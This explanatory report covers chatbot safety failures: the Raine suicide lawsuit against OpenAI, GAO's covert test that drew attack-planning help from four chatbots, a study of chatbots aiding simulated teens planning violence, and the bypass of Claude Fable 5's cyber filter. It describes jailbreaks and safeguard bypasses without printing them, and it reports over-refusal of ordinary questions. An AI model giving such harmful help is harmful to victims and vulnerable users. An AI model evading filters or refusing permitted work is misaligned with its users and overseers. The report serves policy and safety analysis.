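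The parents say in the amended complaint that the controls are optional, so they protect only children whose parents find them and switch them on. They also say that a Washington Post reporter got past the controls within minutes, and that the controls don't alert parents when a child discusses self-harm. But by February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) stated that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use. OpenAI may have added these after the complaint, or the complaint may have been wrong. In the same update, OpenAI promised a "trusted contact" feature, which lets an adult choose someone for ChatGPT to notify when the user may need support.

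For teenagers whose parents don't set up controls, OpenAI (2025) was building a system to predict whether a user is over or under 18. Such a system will mistakenly restrict some adults and leave some teenagers with adult settings. It would probably have added little in Adam's case because, according to the original complaint, ChatGPT's memory had already recorded that he was 16. OpenAI needed a rule for how ChatGPT should treat minors more than a better estimate of his age.

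OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but relaxed some of its mental health restrictions a month later, according to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Altman said in October 2025 that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. These false positives are a real problem, but OpenAI could avoid many of them by reserving the strictest rules for minors and for conversations that already show signs of danger.

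Most of the published measurements come from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, and that OpenAI called the updated model over 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. In February, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If 1 in 1,000 of them had such a conversation in a week, a 5% failure rate would affect 45,000 people. The real number could be much lower, since test conversations are usually harder than ordinary ones and a problematic answer doesn't always lead to harm.

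OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates that detect risk as it emerges over time. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations involving suicide or self-harm. It also reports a 39% improvement in such cases for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If a model had answered safely 60% of the time, 50% more safe answers would raise that rate to 90%, but 50% fewer unsafe answers would raise it only to 80%.

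Independent evidence is more limited. Fortune (2025) describes a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all needed "further refinement" in how they answered questions about suicide. But the study came out on the day the parents sued, so it can't show whether the later changes worked. The Washington Post later tested the parental controls, but not how ChatGPT responds to someone in distress. OpenAI now simulates extended conversations in its own tests, which suits the fault it described. Outside researchers should run similar tests on the finished product, including the routing and age settings that a test of the bare model would miss.

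### Can a user's breach of the terms excuse the provider?

OpenAI's filing blamed Adam's death at least partly on his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as Thubron quotes it. The company pointed to its terms, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, get round its safeguards, or treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. The terms also require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. OpenAI says Adam broke the term on safeguards, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

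A user's breach of contract doesn't automatically excuse the maker of a dangerous product. Under US product liability law, it matters whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen how people would use the product. A chair maker knows that people will stand on chairs to reach shelves, and has to design for that. A label forbidding it doesn't make it less foreseeable. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Less extraordinary misuse can still reduce the damages, because a jury can divide the fault between the maker and the user.

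OpenAI's argument about foreseeability looks weak. A term that bans asking about self-harm is evidence that the company expected some people to ask. OpenAI also ran classifiers to detect such messages, and the parents say these flagged Adam's messages hundreds of times. It is no surprise that a 16-year-old would use ChatGPT without formal permission. OpenAI made its statement about long conversations four months after Adam died, so the parents would still need to show what the company knew, or should have known, before his death.

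Even if the use was foreseeable, the parents must show that the product was defective. The amended complaint relies on both of California's tests for a defective design. A product is defective under the first test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, and under the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The California Supreme Court has held that under the second test, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

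A warning usually doesn't excuse a defective design. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote in its 1998 summary of product liability law, which many courts consult, that warnings don't substitute for a reasonably safe design. It said that a maker who can reasonably design out a risk should do so instead of warning about it. Engineers use a similar safety hierarchy. The institute's 1965 summary was more favourable to manufacturers and let a seller assume that people would read and obey a warning. Some defendants still cite it, but that assumption seems a poor fit for a person in crisis, whose judgement may be impaired in the same way that makes the warning necessary.

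ChatGPT's crisis messages also warned Adam only that he might need help, not that the chatbot could become less safe as he went on using it. His parents' separate claim for failure to warn concerns this second danger. They argue that a proper warning would have let them supervise or prevent his use. Even a hundred helpline referrals would not have alerted them, because the referrals appeared in a private conversation.

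Gizmodo reports that the parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If OpenAI really did instruct the model never to leave the conversation, this is a good reply to the charge that Adam shouldn't have continued it, but a less complete reply to the claim that he got around a safeguard. A user who disguises a request to get past a refusal has done more than use the product as offered, and a jury might assign him some fault for that. But a provider that expects teenagers in distress to try to get around its safeguards should build a block that withstands simple attempts, or at least notice when the same user keeps trying.

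OpenAI probably has a better argument about causation. It says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people around him had ignored his requests for help. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and nobody can test what would have happened without ChatGPT. But his parents don't have to prove that it was the only cause. They claim that its design was a "substantial factor". OpenAI could cite the crisis messages as evidence that it tried to help, but the parents could cite them as evidence that the system detected a crisis and continued the conversation.

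### What courts have decided by late 2026

No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence in the Raine case. By February 2026, according to OpenAI, a California court had joined the lawsuit with other mental health cases against the company in a single proceeding. Joining cases can save time on shared evidence but can also delay the first trial.

The nearest federal ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether ChatGPT was defective. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, claims in federal court that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked for the suit to be dismissed as a duplicate of one his mother's estate had brought in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 because the two deaths raise different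 questions.

In May 2025, Florida judge Anne Conway let product liability claims proceed in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy, but only where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict.

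Legal experts told the Daily Journal that the Raine case could depend on the same free-speech question. OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. This defence seems weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because ChatGPT writes its own replies. If either defence succeeded, a court might never decide whether a user's breach of the terms matters.

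In a case about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument may work better there than in the Raines' California case, because a company has less control over what a user does to strangers than over what its chatbot tells a user, and because the Raines say OpenAI's system had flagged the danger to Adam.

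In 2026, juries in Santa Fe and Los Angeles found that products made by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, harmed children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). The verdicts suggest that juries will hold a technology company responsible for how it designs its products. In the New Mexico case, a judge later added more than $500 million to the jury's $375 million award and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users. Meta is appealing both verdicts, and a social network differs from a chatbot in ways that could matter on appeal.

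On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). These suits may avoid some of the difficulty of proving causation, since a consumer protection case can focus on what a company told the public. Two days later Tech Justice Law, which had helped bring the original Raine complaint, announced three more lawsuits against the company, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

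### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has answered in legislation some questions that American courts are still considering. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. A person can claim compensation for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, without proving that the maker was careless. They must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although a court can presume either in some cases, such as when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

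A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. According to the directive's recitals, which guide judges on how to read it, foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as some behaviour by children. The recitals also state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company can't exclude liability to an injured person by contract, but a court can reduce or refuse compensation if that person was partly at fault.

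A plaintiff with a case like the Raines' would start in a stronger position under these rules. OpenAI couldn't rely on its terms alone, and a hundred crisis messages wouldn't be enough to show that the design was safe. The directive also makes a company responsible for defects that arise after release while it still controls the software, for example through an update. That would matter if a provider loosened its model's rules on self-harm months after launch, as the Raines allege OpenAI did.

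A chatbot company could still try to avoid liability by arguing that a harmful answer is merely information, which isn't a product according to the directive's recitals. For that reason, the publisher of an e-book isn't liable under the directive for the book's content. The better view is probably that the defect lies in the system that generated that answer for that user, but national courts, and eventually the EU's Court of Justice, will have to decide.

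## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the US congressional audit agency, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by acting as someone planning an attack, and got usable attack-planning information from all four. Such a user wants the chatbot to keep answering and will often hide the reason for asking, whereas a person in distress may welcome an interruption that points to help.

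GAO normally reviews the work of government. It tested the chatbots because Senator Maggie Hassan had asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools, and it didn't tell the companies beforehand, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). It finished the report on 16 October and released it on 18 November, but left out the prompts and the methods the investigators used to get past the safeguards.

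### How GAO ran the test

GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick four widely used US platforms, then randomly assigned two to each of two scenarios, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The scenarios were an attack with an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm. The investigators posed as ordinary users. They tested the consumer versions available that spring, which were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). GAO's report labels the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers.

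Safeguards on all four platforms reacted by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO said the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO then checked the information through its own research, site visits and conversations with experts, and judged the plans "largely viable". The plans had some mistakes, including inaccurate maps and overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). The investigators changed some checks for safety and didn't test every instruction. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed.

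MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, though many headlines credited the chatbots with whole plans. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. GAO pointed to additional information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. Even if it did, the source of the other details affects how worrying the result is. If the investigators filled gaps with professional knowledge, a novice with the same chatbot would end up with a worse plan.

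### What four tests can establish

GAO tested each platform once. It agreed with Anthropic that this was too few trials for statistical significance, that the results captured one point in time, and that they didn't support comparisons between platforms. GAO also gave two of the platforms a different scenario from the other two, so even a large difference in results between the two pairs might have come from the scenario.

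Four successes in four attempts are still some evidence of how often investigators like these would succeed. If they had a 47% chance of getting past each platform, they would get past all four only about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Their true success rate is therefore probably higher than 47%, though this calculation assumes that the four platforms are equally hard to get past and applies only to people with similar skill and patience.

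The safeguards may have worked most of the time without stopping the investigators. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, described a discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. By the company's count, its chatbot gave harmless answers to about a third, refused a third, and redirected a third towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, but he added that the investigators had got what they were after.

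FedScoop doesn't name the company, but it may well be OpenAI, which reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its policies. Over 325 tries, even a block that works 99% of the time would very probably fail at least once, so OpenAI's count is compatible with GAO's result. A count of bad responses may also miss part of the problem, because an investigator could combine many answers that each comply with the policy into something that clearly violates it.

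### How the companies replied

All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. OpenAI gave the most specific evidence. It reran the requests behind the 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Astra refused the prompts that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered failures.

OpenAI ran this comparison itself, and GAO didn't verify it. Even if the results are accurate, replayed prompts are easier for a model to pass than the original test. Investigators choose each prompt after reading the previous answer, so they would have tried something else when Astra refused. The rerun is decent evidence that OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about. To find out whether Astra is harder to get past, GAO would need to give new investigators the same 12 hours with it.

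A newer model is not necessarily safe. GAO's 2025 briefing on misuse noted that researchers claimed to have circumvented one new system's safeguards a day after its release. But an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the tests had taken place months earlier on an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). The complaint is fair, since any audit that takes several months to publish will describe products that have since changed. The remedy is more frequent outside testing, which the companies' own assurances can't replace.

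SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, explained that it does not moderate all accounts the same way, and that the paid US accounts GAO used had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. But someone planning an attack in the United States could easily live there and have a credit card, so country and payment status seem to be poor guides to this kind of danger.

Google said it expects users to follow its policy against generating content that enables dangerous activities, but this won't deter someone prepared to kill people.

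Anthropic accepted that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). It said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked GAO for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results. GAO was right to keep its methods out of a public report, but sharing them privately with each company would help the companies fix the faults and challenge any errors in the findings.

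The companies also responded slowly during the tests. One suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of chat histories, which does little once the user has read the answers. GAO couldn't determine whether these removals were a safeguard or an error.

### Would a web search have done as well?

Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no baseline. The investigators didn't try the same task without a chatbot, so the test can't show "uplift", which is how much more a user can do with the tool than without it.

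GAO conceded that the details the platforms gave were "not novel" and that many were on the internet, according to CBS News. But it argued that the chatbots had completed in hours what "could have taken weeks or months", and could raise ideas that basic research wouldn't readily turn up. GAO also told Anthropic that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work, so the claim about weeks or months is a judgement. The claim is plausible, because collecting scattered facts and fitting them to a particular place and date takes time, and chatbots do this well for harmless tasks like planning a holiday. How much time they save an attacker is still unknown.

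A controlled comparison would randomly assign people with similar knowledge to different tools and give them the same task and time limit. One group would use ordinary web search. A second would also have a chatbot with its normal safeguards, and a third would have the same chatbot with the safeguards switched off. Experts would grade the results without knowing which tools each person had used, and record how many people finished, how long they took, and how many serious errors remained.

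The third group is needed to separate what the model can do from what its safeguards prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of people finish the task with web search, 30% with the ordinary chatbot and 50% with the unprotected one. The unprotected model then provides an uplift of 30 percentage points, which the safeguards reduce to 10. With its design, GAO couldn't tell this situation apart from one where everyone would have finished with a search engine.

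Such a study would need about 300 people in each group to detect the difference between 20% and 30% with reasonable reliability. Researchers would also need a harmless stand-in for the task, such as planning something lawful that requires similar research, because they shouldn't train hundreds of volunteers to plan attacks. The stand-in would make the result less certain, since a model may refuse a dangerous request but answer its harmless equivalent. Many search engines now display AI-written summaries, so the researchers would have to decide whether ordinary search still includes them.

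A chatbot can also add encouragement to the information it gives. A reporter for Mother Jones (2026) spent about 20 minutes simulating a plan for a mass shooting with ChatGPT, without stating an intention to kill. ChatGPT gave extensive advice "with lots of encouragement" before its safeguards stopped the conversation. This was only one conversation, but a search engine wouldn't have praised the user. A study that graded only the finished plan wouldn't measure any effect of this encouragement on someone who was still undecided.

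Real attackers have used chatbots. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, describes two cases from 2025: an explosion in Las Vegas whose perpetrator had consulted ChatGPT, and a stabbing at a Finnish school by a 16-year-old who had spent months refining his plan with a chatbot. These cases don't establish that either attack would have failed or never happened without AI. In March 2026 Representative August Pfluger asked GAO to review how AI had changed terrorists' abilities, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026). A review of actual cases could complement the covert test by examining what attackers asked for and whether they used the answers.

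Even a small uplift gives providers a reason to refuse, because a refusal slows the user down, and some people who plan violence on impulse may not bother to continue. But the smaller the uplift, the fewer harmless requests a provider can justify blocking to prevent it. A history student asking about a past bombing should get an answer if the same facts are in an encyclopedia.

### Ten chatbots that researchers asked plainly

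GAO's investigators had to overcome refusals, but in an earlier study with CNN, the Center for Countering Digital Hate often met none. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys in November and December 2025 and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Character.AI, Replika and Snapchat's My AI.

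In each scenario, two messages suggested that the user was considering violence and two more asked for help with it. According to Gizmodo, the researchers used plain questions and ran each combination twice, producing 720 answers, or 72 per chatbot.

Eight of the ten chatbots typically helped. On average, the chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence about 12% of the time, according to Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks*. Results varied widely by chatbot. ASIS International reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its tests and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and My AI refused more than half the time. Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its answers.

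Claude seems to account for most of the discouragement. Its 76% is about 55 answers, out of about 86 discouraging answers (12% of 720) across all ten chatbots. That leaves roughly 31 out of 648, or about 5%, for the other nine. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, even though answers to similar scenarios aren't fully independent.

The study counts ordinary facts, such as the address of a public building, as help with violence. Unlike GAO, its investigators did not check whether the answers added up to a workable plan. Still, OpenAI's own standard largely supports counting such facts. The company told GAO that its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, "even if the same information would be appropriate in another context". The first two messages in each scenario supplied that context, and the user appeared to be 13.

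A more serious gap is that the study tested only dangerous conversations, so a chatbot that refused everything would have got a perfect score. To show that a product distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones, researchers would need to put matching questions from, say, a novelist or a worried parent and count the false positives. Claude's habit of discouraging the user from violence is some evidence that it detected the danger, since a filter that only blocked certain words wouldn't usually do that.

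### Provider choice and technical limits

FedScoop quotes Walsh as saying that finding the morals or cause behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". That reasonably describes GAO's test, where investigators were trying to get past the safeguards, but it is less convincing for the plain requests in the other study. If no chatbot could recognise danger from a few openly worrying messages, all ten should have done about equally badly. At least one did far better, using technology available at the same time.

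Gizmodo calls Snapchat's My AI a ChatGPT wrapper, meaning a product that puts its own interface on OpenAI's model. Yet My AI refused more than half the time, while ChatGPT was among the eight chatbots that typically helped. If the two were running similar models, the difference probably came from instructions or filters that Snapchat had added, which a model provider could add just as easily. But Snapchat may have been using an older or more limited version, which could also explain the difference.

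Models from a single company can also differ widely. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* describes how the two companies tested each other's models in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily complied with requests to plan terrorist attacks, but o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's models. OpenAI evidently knew how to train a more careful model while it was still offering less careful ones. Part of the difference may be technical, since a model that reasons first has more opportunity to detect what a user is planning, but the provider still decides which models to release.

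Caution also made Claude models much less useful. In the same tests, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions designed to catch hallucinations. Refusing those questions is different from refusing to help with violence, but companies competing for users have a commercial reason to avoid both kinds of refusal.

The cross-tests also found Claude more prone than OpenAI's models to certain jailbreaks. A model can therefore respond well to a plain request and still comply with a disguised one. GAO's results fit this, because Claude was one of the four platforms its investigators got past, months after it had done best in the other study. The differences between products are good evidence that most providers could handle open requests much better, but little evidence that any of them could have kept GAO out by copying Claude.

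Plain requests and determined users call for different tests. For plain requests, a regulator could reasonably expect every large provider to come close to the best rival's refusal rate, as long as the regulator also measures false positives. Hassan plans early hearings on AI safety and is considering mandatory testing, and that comparison would be a practical place to start. For determined users, a standard that allowed no bypasses would probably fail every product, so a better test would measure how much time and skill a bypass takes. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours in spring 2026. If teams with similar experience repeated the exercise every few months, changes in that time would show whether the improvements the companies describe make any difference to an attacker.

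## Claude Fable 5, withdrawn after its filter was bypassed

The four chatbots that GAO tested stayed on the market after investigators got past their safeguards. But in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it, because the US government had learned of one way to bypass its filter. Anthropic said the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, while a White House adviser described it as access to a cyber weapon. They disagreed about how much more someone can do with a bypassed model than without it, a question that GAO's test did not answer.

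### How the safety margin works

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to a small group of trusted organisations, and released Fable 5 for everyone else.

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). At launch, when a classifier detected such a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. In its launch post, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.

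A weaker answer from Opus 4.8 is usually more useful than a refusal, and it gives an attacker little because that model was already on sale. According to the system card, a safety document Anthropic published with Fable 5, this arrangement means that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups because defenders need much of the same help as attackers. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group, "low-risk dual use", includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic considers most of this group harmless but deliberately blocks much of it as a "safety margin".

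The margin can keep dangerous requests blocked even when a disguise lowers their risk scores. In an invented example, a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for risk, and the dangerous ones score 80 or more. If the company blocks only from 80, a disguise that lowers every score by 20 lets through nearly all the dangerous requests. If it blocks from 50, the same disguise lets through requests that would otherwise score between 50 and 69, but every dangerous request still scores at least 60 and stays blocked. The wider margin also blocks harmless requests that score between 50 and 79.

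Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies bypasses by how much they unlock. A minor bypass unlocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes the ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of them. The margin helps most against disguises that mislead the classifier slightly, but does little against a universal bypass, which can make even very dangerous requests look safe.

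### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

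It isn't clear why Amazon ran the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The Commerce Department then set a 90-minute deadline, according to Fortune (2026). At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

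Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend. Over the next two weeks the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### Was the bypass dangerous?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation. New Kerala (2026) quotes him as finding it "difficult to fathom" how a bypass that let people operate such a weapon could not be serious. An official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable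 than Mythos.

Officials may also have had a more urgent reason, since Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. But according to Nolan, Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

Anthropic disputes much of this account. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and hadn't received any details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. When it later tested this claim, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws, and every model it tried, including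 its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report, and that defenders need exactly this kind of help from AI. Anthropic itself had chosen to show her the report. The trade publication Techzine also considered the bypass "minor" at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics. According to Anthropic, even researchers at the AI testing centre of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, although a strong filter can still have a serious hole.

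Calling the bypass "minor" seems to understate it slightly. Anthropic lists writing exploits among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, and the company's first statement mentioned the flaws but not the exploit code.

A bigger problem is that the comparison with weaker models covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Both strong and weak models can find easy flaws, so the weaker models' success doesn't show what else someone could have done by using the technique on Fable 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes use the flaws in Amazon's report. A better test would use the technique on flaws that weaker models can't find.

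On the public evidence, the bypass looks minor and the government's response excessive. A brief pause for that better test would have been easy to defend for a model this capable. But the order cut off allies as well as adversaries, and by Anthropic's account the government didn't explain the specific danger in it. Anthropic argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases, and GAO's results that spring suggest Anthropic was right, since all four chatbots would have failed that standard. But Amazon's full report isn't public, and the government may have had evidence it couldn't share.

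Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might also discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. If a minor bypass can lead to a company's best product being taken off the market, the company has less reason to look hard for bypasses or report them.

### Scoring a bypass

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass was. Security engineers already have a common scale for ordinary software flaws. In July Anthropic published a draft of a similar scale for AI, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

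Assessors score a bypass on four criteria and add up the scores to get a level. They can raise that level, for example if the company can't fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. Based only on public accounts, the Fable 5 bypass might score roughly as follows.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Fable 5 bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers far beyond their existing tools | Zero, if weaker models can do everything it made possible |
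| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets and kinds of attack | Probably low: several flaws, but only one piece of exploit code |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill | Unclear: Amazon's researchers demonstrated an exploit, not an attack |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low while Amazon kept it confidential, higher after press coverage |

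A bypass with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. On Anthropic's evidence, the US government therefore shut down a model over a finding classed as informational on the scale. If the technique had given access to the full abilities of Mythos, it would have scored near the top for capability gain and could have reached a high level overall. The scale alone couldn't have settled the dispute, but under it both sides would have needed the same experiment, a measurement of the capability gain.

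Capability gain depends on which tools already exist. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, a bypass that got a model to find it would have been severe. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is sensible for deciding which bypass to fix first. But if a careless company releases a powerful model with a poor filter, that model becomes one of the existing tools, and bypasses of competitors' models then score lower. Severity scores could fall across the industry while attackers were getting more help than before. A regulator would therefore also need to track what attackers can do with the most permissive model available.

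Companies also have an incentive to give low scores to bypasses of their own safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the CJS scale but object that companies grade reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish. They want an independent body to grade each bypass and notify every affected company. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported bypasses himself. In October 2025 he sent xAI a universal bypass that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

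The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published version 1.0 of its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It uses nearly the same four criteria, each scored from zero to three, and again gives the most weight to capability gain. The Forum says a company should handle a bypass that scores zero through its ordinary policies, and that such a bypass may still be harmful. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm whether Anthropic had helped write the Forum's.

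### How well the filters hold

Anthropic first published results for classifiers of this type in early 2025. The classifiers were designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a test with 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, 86% succeeded against a model with only its trained refusals, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The classifiers also blocked an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by about 24%.

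A redesigned version in January 2026 cut the extra computing to about 1% by running a light check on every exchange and a heavier one only on those that looked suspicious. It refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Over 10 million requests, that would be 5,000 refusals, compared with 38,000 extra refusals for the older version. Neither figure applies to Fable 5, whose classifiers cover more subjects and have a much wider margin.

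The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal bypass. In December 2025 it reported that they had needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The second bypass took roughly 40 times as long, but that is still only a day's work for an expert. AISI had found a universal bypass in every system it tested.

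Fable 5 appears to be even harder to bypass. Before its release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty, which pays people for finding faults, without finding a universal bypass, though AISI made progress towards one during a brief test. Another tester sent Fable 5 harmful cyber requests as single messages, some disguised with one of 30 publicly known techniques, and it complied with none. But Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic itself warned in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

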